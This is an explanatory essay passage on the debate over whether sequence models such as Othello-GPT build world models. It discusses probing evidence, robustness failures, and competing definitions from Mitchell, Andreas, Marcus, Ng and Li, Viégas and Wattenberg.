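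This could explain why the Othello networks studied by Vafa and colleagues tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. It explains illegal moves less convincingly, because the poorly represented squares don't affect which moves are legal next. A mistake about such a square could cause an illegal move only if it lasted until the square did affect which moves were legal.

Data coverage also can't be the whole explanation, because the training objective evidently affects robustness too. Teoh and colleagues trained models on the same random taxi routes, and the one that also learned to predict its own next internal state handled detours better than the ordinary next-token model.

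### What counts as a world model

Researchers who accept all these results can still disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a world model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects several definitions of the term in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the first of two essays she wrote on the question in February 2025. In her summary, a world model captures something causal and abstract about the world, is easy to use, and is relevant to the tasks at hand, and a large set of statistical associations isn't enough to count as one.

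Mitchell also describes a scale of models proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as an example. The weakest model is a table of memorised answers. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell counts the geometry that language models learn from place names as a map, and knows of little evidence that they contain simulators.

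In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell applies her definition of a world model to Othello-GPT. The early nonlinear probes didn't impress her, because a powerful probe might compute the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. She found the linear probe results more convincing, especially after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove them. She accepts that the board representation is causal and relevant to the task, but not that anyone has shown it to be abstract or efficient. She writes that if the network really uses a bag of local rules, it resembles Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well with a complicated system of circles.

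Mitchell adds that such rules couldn't easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board. Adapting to a larger board is a reasonable standard for abstraction, but it is hard to apply to Othello-GPT. The model has no tokens for the extra squares, so it couldn't play on that board without further training, however good its internal model. A fairer test would be whether it learns the larger game faster than a network trained from scratch.

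Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, also sets a high standard. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he argues that language models can't build adequate, interpretable models of the world and keep them up to date. One of his examples is a chess game in which a pawn moves sideways across several squares. The tests by Vafa and colleagues are demanding in a different way, since they require a model to treat equivalent sequences alike and to use the state when it learns new tasks.

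Others accept weaker evidence of a world model. In his letter *Does AI understand the world*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls the Othello work a "compelling demonstration" that language models build world models. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also describes Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the board and the rules.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg made a careful case for a lower standard five months after Mitchell's essays. They require a state that a probe can read, that isn't already easy to read from the input or output, and that affects the output. They don't require the network to be able to simulate actions or perform well. They think the debates are really about how networks work, and often about whether good performance could carry over to new kinds of input.

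Their definition also allows for a "local" world model that operates only in some situations, and they speculate that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. A local world model can be readable and affect the model's output, yet be useless outside those situations. One can therefore accept that Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense without expecting it to behave robustly. Mitchell's definition implies more about behaviour in new situations, but a successful probe and a successful edit aren't enough to show that a model meets it.

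Human knowledge is patchy too. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto on which only the highways are correct. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Mitchell thinks people probably also combine abstract models with rules of thumb. She suggests that limited memory and processing speed force people to generalise, while a large network has room for an enormous number of specific rules. A September 2025 overview in Quanta Magazine calls such rules "hardly worthless" because a language model can store so many of them.

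The comparison with people is a good reply to the claim that a single failure proves a network has no world model, since by that standard people would have none either. Yetman adds that robustness always depends on the task, so it would be odd to judge how good someone is at making friends by whether they can befriend jellyfish.

People's mental maps have gaps too, but that doesn't make a model more reliable where its own map is wrong. The gaps can also differ in kind. Experienced chess players may choose worse moves in an unfamiliar position, but they seldom forget how a pawn moves. The chess models in the adversarial tests often made illegal moves, even though they had trained on up to 16 million games.
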